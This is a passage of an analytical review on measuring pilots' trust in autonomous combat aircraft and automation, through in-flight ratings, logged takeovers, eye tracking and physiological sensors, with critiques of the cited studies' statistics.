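Other results also suggest that early experience has a lasting effect on trust. In the drone experiment, Hartzler and colleagues found that participants rejected more good recommendations when a mission had opened with poor ones. Desai and colleagues found that trust in robots was slow to change, which would have a similar effect. CONS makes a more direct test possible, comparing ratings from shortly before and after the quality of the advice changes. If trust does stay high after a good start, a pilot could keep relying on an aircraft for some time after its sensors begin to fail.

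### Why did only the questionnaire match performance?

After each mission, participants also completed a 12-item version of Schaefer's scale. Scielzo and Lin combined its positive items into one score, which correlated with time-weighted CONS at r = 0.59, so the two measures share about 35 percent of their variation. Some of this agreement comes from the experiment's design, because both scores should fall when the advice is bad. This makes them correlate across missions even if they rank participants' trust differently.

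Only the post-mission score correlated significantly with performance. It correlated at 0.41 with how accurately participants told targets from decoys, and at 0.48 with how often they followed the recommendations. The CONS correlations were positive but not significant, although the paper's discussion describes both measures as related to performance.

One possible explanation is that people already knew how they had done when they filled in the scale. Outcomes affect trust even when the software performs the same. In the image experiment, Yang and colleagues looked at trials in which a participant first chose the right image and the software then recommended the wrong one. Trust fell by an average of 5.0 points when the participant's final answer was wrong, but by 3.7 when it was right. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*,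 found that people tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A pilot who is pleased with a mission may therefore give the aircraft some of the credit.

But participants also learned outcomes during the missions, from a report after each track, and the time-weighted score gives more weight to the ratings made soonest after these reports. Participants knew all their results when they filled in the scale, but only their results so far when they gave a CONS rating. That difference shrinks as the mission goes on, so it seems too small to explain why one measure correlated with performance and the other didn't.

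The weak result for CONS is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The mission people were flying accounted for about half of the variation in both CONS scores and accuracy, and both were higher in the missions with good or initially good advice. Across all the missions together, this alone should produce a correlation of perhaps 0.4 or 0.5. The correlation would disappear only if, among people flying the same mission, those with more trust did clearly worse. That is plausible where the advice was bad, because people who trusted it would attack decoys, but where the advice was good, they should have done better. Missing data may have contributed, since the correlations between the post-mission scale and performance cover only 71 to 81 of the 112 missions. The published figures aren't enough to resolve the discrepancy, and they are a poor basis for preferring either measure.

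A valid measure of trust need not correlate with performance. Following good advice improves performance and following bad advice worsens it, so the two effects can cancel out when operators receive both. Hartzler and colleagues, whose missions were half good advice and half poor, found no meaningful correlation between CONS and performance either. Performance should depend more on how well trust matches the quality of the advice at the time. To test that, researchers would need to compare each trust rating with the quality of the recommendation the operator had when giving it.

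### Changes between prompts

A pilot may have only a few seconds to decide whether to take over, but CONS prompts come every 30 to 45 seconds. Suppose a pilot's trust falls for ten seconds and then recovers, and the pilot rates it only when prompted, every 45 seconds. The chance that a prompt comes during those ten seconds is 10/45, or about 22 percent. If none does, the record shows steady trust. If one does, the low rating carries forward to the next report, so the drop appears to last 45 seconds.

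Late answers widen the gaps. In the drone experiment, a prompt appeared after 30 seconds and a researcher stepped in up to 60 seconds later. A rating could come 90 seconds late, half the length of a three-minute block of advice.

Operators could fill the gaps by updating their ratings without a prompt, but people seem to do this mostly once they can see how things have turned out. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 students directed a robot arm on a simulated space station and could move a trust slider at any time. The arm ran under one of two named algorithms, one that always placed blocks correctly and one that misplaced half of them. On a 100-point scale, the students moved the slider up by an average of 16 points for the good algorithm and down by 15 for the bad one, but they used it in only 556 of the 2,061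 arm moves they watched.

For the moves that students did rate, Dekarske and colleagues modelled when the rating came. In their model, a student was roughly seven to ten times as likely to give a rating at any given moment after the robot put the block down as before. A combat pilot's trust matters most before the outcome is clear, while the pilot can still take over. Most ratings came during the last of the four moves in each trial, after which the students had unlimited time. During the earlier moves, ratings dropped off when the robot picked up the next block.

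If pilots behave the same way, ratings will be missing mainly from the busiest parts of a flight. Carrying the last rating forward would then fill those gaps with ratings from calmer periods. An analyst could record each rating's age and discard the old ones, but that would leave no measurement for the busy periods, when the aircraft needs one.

### The effect of asking

More frequent prompts would leave smaller gaps, but each answer takes some attention away from the mission. The closest evidence concerns workload rather than trust. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, a 1996 paper in *Ergonomics*, describes an experiment in which people rated their workload during a tracking task. The ratings agreed with other measures of workload, but people tracked less well during the periods when they had to give them. This happened whether they answered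 by hand or aloud, so spoken ratings may still distract pilots.

Hartzler and colleagues say CONS caused minimal disruption, but acknowledge that the spoken reminders may have added an unknown amount of workload. Participants in both their experiment and Scielzo and Lin's used CONS in every mission, so neither experiment can show how people would have performed without it.

Asking pilots about their trust may also change it. A pilot who has to rate an agent every 45 seconds may start looking for reasons to trust or distrust it, and may check its work more often than a pilot who is not asked. The prompts would then reduce overtrust in the test, and squadron pilots flying without them would trust the same agent more than the test suggested. Dekarske and colleagues left their slider where each student had last put it because they thought resetting it would prompt a new rating at that moment,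 rather than when the student felt a change. They argue that prompts yield more ratings but alter people's attention, though they did not test this. Researchers could do so by switching the prompts off in a random half of missions and comparing how often participants check the software's advice.

If the aircraft acted on the ratings, pilots would soon learn to use them as a control. For example, a pilot might give a low rating to make the aircraft more cautious. The rating would then reflect what the pilot wanted the aircraft to do, which may differ from how much the pilot trusted it. One of the students reported moving the slider to see whether it affected the robot, although the robot's accuracy did not depend on it.

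## What do a pilot's actions reveal about trust?

Researchers can use an aircraft's computers to log what pilots do without asking them anything, even in the busiest parts of a flight. They then have to infer trust from the log, which is difficult because the same action can have several causes.

### How software logs each action

The simplest log lists when the pilot switched the autonomy on and off. If the agent flew 12 minutes of a 15-minute engagement, the pilot relied on it 80 percent of the time. When the autonomy gives advice, the software also has to record whether the pilot opened the data behind a recommendation before responding to it. The table lists the main measures, most of them from *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, along with some causes other than trust that could produce the same record.

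| Action | What the software records | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | When the pilot takes control back | Low trust | A safety rule, boredom |
| Reliance | Share of time the autonomy has control | High trust | The pilot is too busy to take over |
| Delegation | When the pilot hands over a task unprompted | High trust | High workload, a tedious task |
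| Compliance | Whether the pilot accepts advice without opening the data | High trust | Lack of time, orders |
| Verification | Whether the pilot opens the data before deciding | Low trust | Spare time, a rule that requires a check |
| Rejection | Whether the pilot dismisses advice without opening the data | Low trust | The pilot already has another plan |
| Response time | Delay between an alarm and the pilot's first action | High trust if slow | Attention on another task |

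Compliance can make trust look higher than it is. A pilot who was already going to attack a target will accept advice to attack it, whatever they think of the software. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own choice before showing them the advice, and count only the cases where the advice differs and the person switches. This works in a laboratory, but a pilot in combat has no time to make each decision once before seeing the advice and again afterward.

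Response times are also easy to misread. Accepting advice quickly suggests trust, because the person did not stop to evaluate it, but responding quickly to an alarm suggests a lack of trust, because people who rely heavily on automation are less ready to step in. Experiments on response time have given mixed results, and some researchers advise caution in using it to measure trust.

Analysts often turn such records into rates, which hides the order of events. If a pilot follows four recommendations and refuses one, the rate is 0.8 whether the pilot refused the first recommendation or the last one, just after a sensor failed.

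### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

A pilot deciding whether to take over has to consider whether they would do better than the agent. In 1994, Lee and Moray found that people running an automated plant tended to leave the automation on when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own control, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher.

In the simplest model, a pilot's choice of whether to take over from the agent depends on T − S, where T is trust in the agent and S is self-confidence. Suppose two pilots both rate their trust at 6 out of 10, but one rates their own ability to fly the intercept at 8 and the other at 4. T − S is −2 for the first pilot and +2 for the second, so the first is more likely to take over. Anyone who saw only the log would conclude that the first pilot trusted the agent less.

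People also tend to stay in whichever mode they are using. Lee and Moray proposed that operators lean towards manual control but dislike switching, so they take over only when their distrust outweighs that reluctance. According to Lee and See, a model that included this inertia accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in how people relied on the automation.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation copied each participant's behaviour and performed exactly as well, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. They also cite a comparison in which students were more self-confident than pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation, perhaps because the pilots knew automation better. Experienced pilots therefore may not always prefer to fly by hand.

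A newer paper, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, cites evidence that more self-confident people may match their trust to the automation's capabilities more closely. If that holds for pilots, a self-confident pilot might take over at better moments without taking over more often.

### Workload, risk and orders

Pilots with a high workload may rely on automation without making any judgment about it. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had other tasks besides monitoring highly reliable automation missed many of its failures, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Researchers repeated the multitasking experiment with experienced pilots and found the same result. Low workload also affects the log, since operators with little to do may check the software just to stay occupied.

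Workload affects whether people follow advice less predictably. Army aviators doing a desktop task were more likely to follow a prompt when they were busy. However, in one of the four missions in Scielzo and Lin's experiment with simulated CCAs, participants who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations (r = −0.51). That mission began with three wrong recommendations, so the bad advice may have created extra work.

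People may be more inclined to take control when the risk is higher. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people ride in a simulated self-driving car, first in sunshine and then in heavy rain, with half of their pay apparently at stake. Takeovers rose from an average of 1.32 per drive to 3.32, and trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. But the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times on the second drive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of greater danger from that of worse driving.

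People may obey orders despite having doubts. Scielzo and Lin's participants had orders to act on high confidence scores, so those who attacked may have been obeying the rule more than trusting the score.

Because so many other things influence behaviour, trust should be only loosely related to it, and recent reviews suggest that it is. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so more trusting people do not necessarily depend more on automation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found fairly low correlations in two experiments in which people steered a simulated ship with advice from an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people followed the aid less when the problems were harder, apparently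 because it made more mistakes on those problems and they came to trust it less.

In older work that looks more favourable to behavioural measures, Muir and Moray reported a high correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. The disagreement may arise partly because Patton and Wickens's low figure concerns differences between people. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust and dependence both rose, though trust ratings rose twice as fast. A change in one pilot's behaviour is therefore probably better evidence about trust than a difference between two pilots, provided that workload, risk and orders stay the same.

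### One takeover, three explanations

Suppose an F-16's log shows that the pilot disengaged the agent at 5,400 feet, while diving at 400 feet per second. The test rules set a floor of 5,000 feet, which the jet would have reached one second later. The log would record the same switch, time and altitude whether the pilot doubted that the agent would pull up in time, expected a perfect recovery but took over because the rules required it above the floor, or got bored after watching the agent fly well for 40 minutes and wanted to fly the last pass by hand.

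Records of many takeovers could help distinguish these explanations. A pilot who distrusts the agent's dives should also take over in steep dives far above the floor. Takeovers that follow a rule should cluster just above 5,000 feet whatever the agent is doing, and those due to boredom should come late in uneventful flights. For a single takeover, the analyst may have to ask the pilot, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* recommends combining behavioural measures with self-reports for this reason. One question right after the takeover takes less attention than a prompt every 45 seconds.

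The log also doesn't show whether the takeover was necessary, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next. Lee and See point out that people can observe this kind of automation only while they rely on it. A pilot who takes over early therefore misses any recovery that might have raised their trust. Engineers could estimate what would have happened by running the same agent in a simulator from the moment of takeover.

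### Impatience and fear in a real aircraft

Flight tests by Ribbit, a Canadian company whose software can taxi, take off, cruise and land a two-seat light aircraft, offer a close parallel to boredom. The aircraft is optionally piloted, meaning it can fly with or without a pilot on board. Any safety pilot on board could disengage the software at any time. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 200 hours of data from 2021 to 2023 to study how the crew's trust had changed.

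Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from their own tests. They then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how their trust in the software changed over time and how much trust they needed at each point to let it continue, called the threshold. In this model, the human steps in when the threshold rises above trust. For example, if trust stays at 0.7 while the threshold climbs from 0.3 to 0.8, the pilot takes over without losing any trust.

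During taxiing, the crew saw little risk, so the threshold for trusting the software was very low. But the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, and test pilots sometimes became impatient and taxied by hand, especially when they were testing another part of the flight. Engineers watching this saw the system working as designed.

During take-off, the threshold rose with speed, vibration and workload, and wind raised it further. The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off raised the pilot's stress and lowered trust, even when the movement was safe. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. It rose fastest and highest during landing, then returned to its taxiing level once the aircraft left the runway.

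In cruise, the pilots' hands moved away from the switch, and trust grew slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots did. The exception was a test that shakes the aircraft at different frequencies to measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew than when the software did, although they knew the software had finer control. They probably felt safer when they caused the motion themselves.

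A pilot's hand over the switch is a promising indicator because it can show readiness to intervene before any takeover, but the study can't establish how well it tracks trust. Participants didn't record their trust levels in flight. They estimated them afterwards, partly from body language and the number and timing of disengagements, so any agreement between those actions and the trust curves is circular. Someone who draws the trust and threshold curves after the flight can also explain any takeover by lowering trust or raising the threshold.

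The sample is also narrow, since it consists of five people who had conducted the tests themselves. The paper does not report how many disengagements occurred in each phase. It does give a credible example of a pilot taking over for reasons other than distrust, and it suggests that analysts should compare take-offs with take-offs and landings with landings. Wang and colleagues call for follow-up tests with specific, repeatable manoeuvres.

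### Hours per disengagement

Companies that test self-driving cars often summarise takeovers as miles per disengagement. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, proposed using hours per disengagement for aircraft. Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who then directed operational testing of the F-35, argued that the service had far too few test aircraft and should use whole squadrons to collect thousands of hours. The presentation contained no disengagement data from aircraft.

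The number of hours matters because a short run without takeovers proves little. Let p be the true probability that a pilot disengages the agent in any one engagement. If engagements are independent and p stays constant, the probability of no disengagements in 80 engagements is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 0.037.

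Eighty engagements without a takeover are therefore still compatible with a true takeover rate as high as about 3.7 percent. To bring that limit below 1 percent, testers would need 299 engagements without a takeover, and to bring it below 0.1 percent, almost 3,000. They would have to restart the count after any major change to the software, because the earlier data would come from a different agent.

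Similarly, if there are no disengagements in a given number of hours, the upper limit on the hourly rate is about three divided by that number. If the 80 engagements lasted three minutes each, they total four hours, and testers could claim only that the agent averages at least 1.3 hours per disengagement. Javorsek cited a similar calculation by RAND, a US research organisation, for self-driving cars. Human driving results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe.

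Disengagements are a less direct measure of safety than deaths, because they also depend on what the pilot notices and decides to do. Suppose two agents each fly 1,000 engagements. The first makes 20 errors that call for a takeover, and its pilots catch 19. The second makes 100, and its pilots, busy with other tasks, also catch 19. Both agents have a disengagement rate of 1.9 percent, even though pilots missed one of the first agent's errors and 81 of the second's.

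Inattention is a realistic concern in a fighter because the agent is meant to free the pilot for other work. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) identifies dividing attention between monitoring the autonomy and other necessary tasks as a key challenge. Javorsek notes in a slide presentation that miles alone are not enough and that operators need to be engaged.

Inferring overtrust from a low override rate is equally risky. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, describe a simulated escort mission in which researchers took frequent overrides as a sign of undertrust and rare ones as a sign of overtrust. These inferences are sound only if the researchers know how often the agent needed overriding, because a pilot who never overrides an agent that never errs has well-calibrated trust.

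Hours per disengagement also depends on the mix of flying. One disengagement in ten minutes of dogfighting gives 0.17 hours per disengagement. Adding five hours of transit with no disengagements raises the average to 5.2 hours, although the agent fought no better. The measure is most useful for comparing flights of the same kind, by attentive pilots, under the same rules.

### One faulty aircraft among four

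Testers can find out whether pilots are paying attention by planting faults at known times and recording which ones the pilots catch. *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, a simulator study of CCAs, used planted faults to test whether one faulty aircraft lowers a pilot's trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, who also led the earlier study of the F-16's collision avoidance system, published it with four colleagues in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

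The pull-down effect occurs when an unreliable machine's errors reduce trust in reliable ones. Earlier evidence on it conflicted. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, cite a 2009 experiment in which errors by some parts of a system lowered trust in its reliable parts, but Lee and See describe plant experiments in which a fault lowered trust only in the controller that had it. The new study tested the effect on 13 experienced active and retired fighter pilots who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35.

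Each pilot flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, monitoring four CCAs each time. In four of the scenarios, one CCA lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. In the design Mator and Piper describe, pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager would tell them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one CCA to attack an important ground target. Pilots also rated their trust and how mentally demanding the CCAs were to work with.

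Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that one unreliable CCA did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the others. Pilots reported a higher workload with the unreliable CCA than with the reliable ones. In some scenarios, the researchers presented the CCAs as two types, with different names and supposedly different capabilities, to see whether this would protect trust in the unaffected type. It made no clear difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the types.

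Failing to find a significant effect among 13 pilots is weak evidence that there is none. A simple comparison of each pilot's average ratings with and without a faulty CCA would have about a 40% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a medium-sized effect. Lyons stressed that the sample was small and said that other researchers need to replicate the result.

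A pilot's choice of CCA for the strike measures only relative trust. Avoiding the one that lagged suggests that the pilot trusts it less than the other three. But a pilot whose trust in all four had fallen would still have to pick one, and would probably avoid the one that lagged. A general loss of trust would have been easier to see if pilots could also have cancelled the strike or carried it out in the crewed fighter.

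The task also made it fairly easy for pilots to lose trust in only the aircraft at fault. The fault was mild, it corrected itself, and pilots who missed it soon learned which aircraft had lagged. In combat, a pilot might notice a problem with the formation without knowing which aircraft caused it, and could then have good reason to trust all four less.

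## Does where a pilot looks show trust?

A pilot may check an agent's work many times without touching a control. An eye tracker can record these checks, which a log of actions misses. Researchers use gaze to measure trust because they expect people to check a system less when they trust it more.

What pilots expect of automation can affect what they notice. In a fatal accident in 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. According to Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, the pilot had expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, to manage the airspeed during the landing and did not notice the speed falling. A gaze record might have shown how often the pilot looked at the airspeed, though people can look at a number without taking it in.

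### How an eye tracker measures gaze

Tobii's *Eye tracking in human factors*, a manufacturer's white paper, describes how eye trackers usually work. Near-infrared light illuminates the eyes, cameras film them, and algorithms calculate where the person is looking as a stream of gaze points. In *Using Eye Tracker To Evaluate Cockpit Design* (2021), a tracker in a transport aircraft simulator produced 40 points a second, accurate to half a degree, or about 6 millimetres on a display 70 centimetres from the eyes.

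Software groups these points into fixations, periods when the eyes stay almost still. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest, such as the airspeed display or the window, and measure how long (dwell time) and how often (glance frequency) the pilot looks at each. If a pilot looks at the agent's status display six times in a minute for 1.5 seconds each, the dwell time is 9 seconds, or 15 percent of the minute, and the glance frequency is six per minute. Two looks of 4.5 seconds each give the same dwell time but leave the display unwatched for longer stretches.

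A transition is a move of the gaze from one area to another. Transitions can be better evidence of checking than dwell time. A pilot who looks back and forth between a recommendation and the sensor data behind it is probably verifying it, while a long look at the recommendation alone could have many explanations.

Researchers often measure the spread of gaze as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of gaze in area i. If a pilot divides their gaze equally among four areas, H is 2 bits, the maximum for four areas. If 85 percent goes to one area and 5 percent to each of the others, H is 0.85 bits.

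### Sunlight, head movement and acceleration

Eye trackers work much worse in a manoeuvring jet. Murthy, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Eye Gaze Controlled Interfaces for Head Mounted and Multi-Functional Displays*, tested eye-tracking glasses in a Hawk, a two-seat jet trainer. One pilot looked at a target while flying at steady accelerations. The average error stayed within about 4 degrees up to 3 g but reached 9.5 degrees at 5 g. At a viewing distance of 70 centimetres, those errors are about 5 and 12 centimetres, and with the larger one the tracker could easily record the pilot's gaze on the wrong display.

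The glasses also lost a lot of data on two ordinary training flights of about 56 minutes each. The eye-camera frames had no gaze data 41.6 percent of the time on a flight with loops, hard turns and practice attacks, and 30.7 percent of the time on a gentle flight. Murthy and colleagues attribute the losses to bright light on the eyes and to the pilot looking down at the cockpit displays while keeping their head level, which took the gaze outside the tracker's range.

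Eye-tracking losses that depend on where the pilot looks would bias a measure of trust. For example, a pilot might spend 20 seconds of a minute looking down at the agent's display and 40 looking elsewhere. If the tracker loses only half of that downward time, the display appears to get 10 of 50 recorded seconds, or 20 percent, when the true share is 33 percent. An analyst could then conclude that the pilot trusts the agent enough to look away, when the pilot is checking it often.

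Glasses also measure gaze relative to the head, so the software needs the head's direction to work out where the pilot is looking. In a simulator, the team's motion sensor for tracking head direction had a typical error of 2 degrees and took up to half a second to settle. Some fighter helmets already track head direction and could supply this data, but the eye cameras would have to fit under the visor and stay in place when the helmet shifts. A camera fixed in the cockpit avoids that problem but may not capture the eyes when the pilot looks over a shoulder.

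Acceleration may also change how pilots look around. In the Hawk, fixations were longest and most frequent in inverted flight at −1 g, and they were either longer or more frequent at 3 g and 5 g than in level flight. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one pilot, but a model trained on level flight might mistake the effects of a hard turn for a change in trust.

### From driving simulators to flight tasks

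Much of the early evidence linking gaze to trust comes from driving simulators. In a 2016 experiment, 35 people did a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. Those who reported more trust checked on the driving less often, and people whose trust grew during the session checked less as it went on. A sample this small could establish a moderate link but not a weak one.

Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, also found that the more participants trusted the automated car, the less they watched the road and the more attention they gave to another task. Gaze and a measure of sweating together predicted trust better than gaze alone.

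When an automated car drives better for some people than for others, it is hard to tell whether trust or the driving itself changes where they look. Wang (2018), in *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, gave one group a simulated car that drove perfectly and another a car that drove poorly, and asked them to rate their trust after each phase. People in the poor car should trust it less, but they also have more to watch. Comparing people whose cars drove the same way would give better evidence that trust itself affects gaze.

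Later work shows that whether more looking means more or less trust depends on what people are looking at. In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, Cai, Demir and colleagues tested 34 drivers and found that higher trust went with more fixations on the displays inside the car. That fits the earlier results, because a driver who trusts the car has less need to watch the road. In a fighter, however, the pilot may use a cockpit display to check on the autonomy, so looking at it more could mean less trust.

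The relationship also appears in desktop tasks that resemble flying. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which automation helped people monitor a system. People looked at the automated task less when they trusted the automation's performance more. There was no such correlation for trust in how the automation worked or in its intended purpose. Gaze may therefore not reveal some doubts, for instance when a pilot trusts an agent to fly well but not to follow the rules of engagement.

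### When the automation almost never fails

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether gaze and trust change together when errors are very rare. In the study, 73 people supervised automation for 40 minutes as it searched three sensor feeds. It made only two errors, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Thirty-four percent of participants noticed the miss, and 67 percent recognised the false alarm. The false alarm was probably easier to catch because people tend to check an alarm but have no prompt to look for a target the automation has missed.

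Trust fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among those who did not. People who noticed the errors also looked at the centre feed more often and for longer. Those who recognised the false alarm had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes around it.

Gaze and trust changed together, but this doesn't show that low trust made people look more. The two-minute window was centred on the error, so it included about a minute afterwards, when people who had just caught a mistake had good reason to look around more. People may also have caught an error by chance. If two people started with equal trust, the one who happened to be looking at the right feed would catch the error and end up trusting the automation less.

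The experiment also shows how looking less can increase trust. A pilot who checks an agent less often sees fewer of its mistakes, which gives them a reason to trust it more and check it even less. A drop in checking could be a sensible response to a reliable agent or the start of this cycle, and the gaze record looks the same in both cases.

### A model that predicts trust from gaze

To use gaze during a mission, an aircraft's software would have to infer a pilot's trust from a short period of eye-tracking data. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, tried to build a model that could do this, using the data that Hartzler and colleagues had recorded in their simulated drone rescues. They expected operators with high trust to fixate longer on important parts of the screen, and those with low trust to look around more as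 they searched for reassurance.

The original experiment had already excluded three people, and the team left out six more whose trust ratings hardly varied. Of the 22 who remained, only five had operated real drones. During the missions, operators gave scores from 1 to 5, called CONS ratings. For each rating, the team turned the gaze data from the previous 30 seconds into a smoothed map, darker where the person had looked more. They labelled each map as low or high trust by comparing the rating with that person's median.

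Next they applied principal components analysis, which finds basic patterns that can be combined in different amounts to rebuild each map. The more similar the maps are, the fewer patterns are needed. Rebuilding the high-trust maps took fewer patterns than rebuilding the low-trust maps, and three of the four main patterns differed significantly between the groups. The high-trust patterns were concentrated in the upper part of the screen, while the low-trust patterns were more spread out.

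Finally, the team reduced every map to 20 numbers, one for each of the 20 main patterns across all the maps, and trained three types of classifier to predict the label. They trained each model on 80 percent of one person's data and tested it on the rest. Logistic regression, which separates the two groups with a straight line, did best, with an accuracy of 76 percent. Its recall for low trust was 1.00, so it found practically all the low-trust maps. Its precision was 0.76, so about a quarter of the maps it labeled low-trust were mislabeled.

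A rule that ignores the eyes and always answers "low trust" would get the same scores. The results cover 1,037 test cases. The paper does not list how many were low-trust, but 792 fits the published scores:

| | Rule answers "low trust" | Rule answers "high trust" |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reported low trust | 792 | 0 |
| Operator reported high trust | 245 | 0 |

The scores of this rule are:

- Accuracy = (792 + 0) / 1,037 = 0.76
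- Precision = 792 / (792 + 245) = 0.76
- Recall = 792 / (792 + 0) = 1.00

The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.87, which also matches the published figure. The published scores are rounded, so the model may not have given the same output every time. But if they were calculated from all the test cases pooled together, the model recognised at most 11 of roughly 250 high-trust maps. If an aircraft used this model to decide when to alert a pilot, the output would be the same for almost the whole flight.

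The other classifiers did no better. The k-nearest-neighbour model, which labels each map by the most similar maps in its training data, had a recall of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.70. Those scores imply that it labelled about nine in ten maps of either kind "low trust". Gibbs and colleagues also tried replacing the 20 numbers with general measures of how clustered the gaze was, and adding a workload index based on the pupils. Neither change raised the best accuracy above 0.76.

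The paper nevertheless describes gaze as a reliable way to identify trust, because the recall and F1-score look high. Reporting accuracy separately for low-trust and high-trust maps would have revealed the problem. The rule that always answers "low trust" gets all the low-trust maps right and none of the high-trust ones, so its average accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

The labels are probably so uneven because many ratings equaled the person's median. Someone who gave ratings of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 has a median of 3, and if a rating at the median counts as low, four of the five are low. The label is also relative to each person's ratings, so a 4 may count as low trust for an operator who switches between 4 and 5.

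The group differences still give some support to the idea that people look around more when they trust a system less. But part of the difference may come from group size, since a set of 245 maps tends to need fewer patterns than a set of 792. The team could check this by sampling the same number of maps from each group. Even a real difference between averages can be useless for classifying single maps if the groups overlap enough.

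The team also trained a model on some people and tested it on others, but it did not perform well. A squadron would therefore have to collect trust ratings from each pilot before a model could learn that pilot's gaze patterns. Those ratings alone would not be enough, since the personal models did no better than giving the same answer every time.

### Other reasons to look

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, treated long looks at automated tasks as a sign of distrust, the opposite of how Gibbs and colleagues used gaze. Both could be right, because people may look at a system's output to use it or watch its work to check it. The Vogl study shows that these motives are hard to tell apart.

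Twenty-four Army aviators did four desktop tasks at once, much like those in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues. In some sessions, the software suggested when to automate a task and the aviator decided. In others, the software automated tasks and returned them to manual control without the aviator's approval. The aviators spent less time looking at the automated fuel-management task in the sessions where they decided when to automate (p = .049). Time spent looking at the other three tasks did not differ significantly, and neither did scores on the TOAST trust questionnaire.

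Vogl and colleagues conclude that the aviators trusted the automation more when they had a choice. But an aviator who may get a task back at any moment has good reason to keep checking it, however well the software is doing. In flight, a pilot who trusts the agent completely may likewise still scan the instruments regularly, out of trained habit or because the test rules require it.

Screen layout also affects where people look. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the aviators their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would step in. The spread of their gaze differed significantly with and without the panel (p < .001), but the combined trust measures did not (p = .098). A flashing symbol or a moving graph can draw a glance even from someone who trusts the system.

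High workload can reverse the expected relationship between gaze and trust. In earlier flight-simulator experiments that Sato describes, people looked at an automated monitoring task less when the main flying task became harder, but also reported less trust in the automation. Someone who inferred trust from gaze alone would have concluded that it had risen. The researchers suggested that people saw less of what the automation did and so judged it less accurately. Sato tested whether priorities played a part by telling some people to put the flying task first and others to treat all tasks equally. The second group trusted the automation's performance less.

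Pilots may also watch an agent's first few intercepts out of curiosity, especially when the aircraft is new, then lose interest as intercepts become routine. Trust often grows over the same period, so a fall in checking during a session, like the one in the 2016 driving experiment, could reflect more trust or less curiosity.

Planted faults, like those in the simulator study of CCAs, could help testers distinguish distrust from habit or the effects of screen layout. If a sensor failed while everything else stayed the same, and the pilot began looking back and forth more often between the agent's recommendation and the sensor data, distrust would be the more likely explanation. A pilot who missed the fault would probably keep looking around as before, so testers would also need to ask what the pilot had seen.

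## Can heart, skin and brain signals show trust?

Heart, skin and brain sensors keep recording when a pilot isn't touching the controls and has no time to answer a question, but none measures trust directly. Researchers have to assume that trust affects something else, such as how alarmed pilots are or how hard they concentrate, which in turn changes the signal.

### What the sensors measure

| Signal | What the sensor picks up | How fast it responds | How a loss of trust might affect it |
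|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | The heart's electrical activity at the chest, or the pulse at the wrist | A few seconds | Alarm or effort raises it |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the time between beats | Usually needs a minute or more of beats | Effort lowers it |
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current crosses the skin, which depends on sweat | Starts to rise after one to three seconds, then fades slowly | Alarm raises it |
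| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp from large groups of brain cells | Thousandths of a second | Closer monitoring changes the strength of some rhythms |
| Near-infrared brain imaging | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface | Peaks about five seconds after the brain activity | Harder thinking raises it at the front of the brain |

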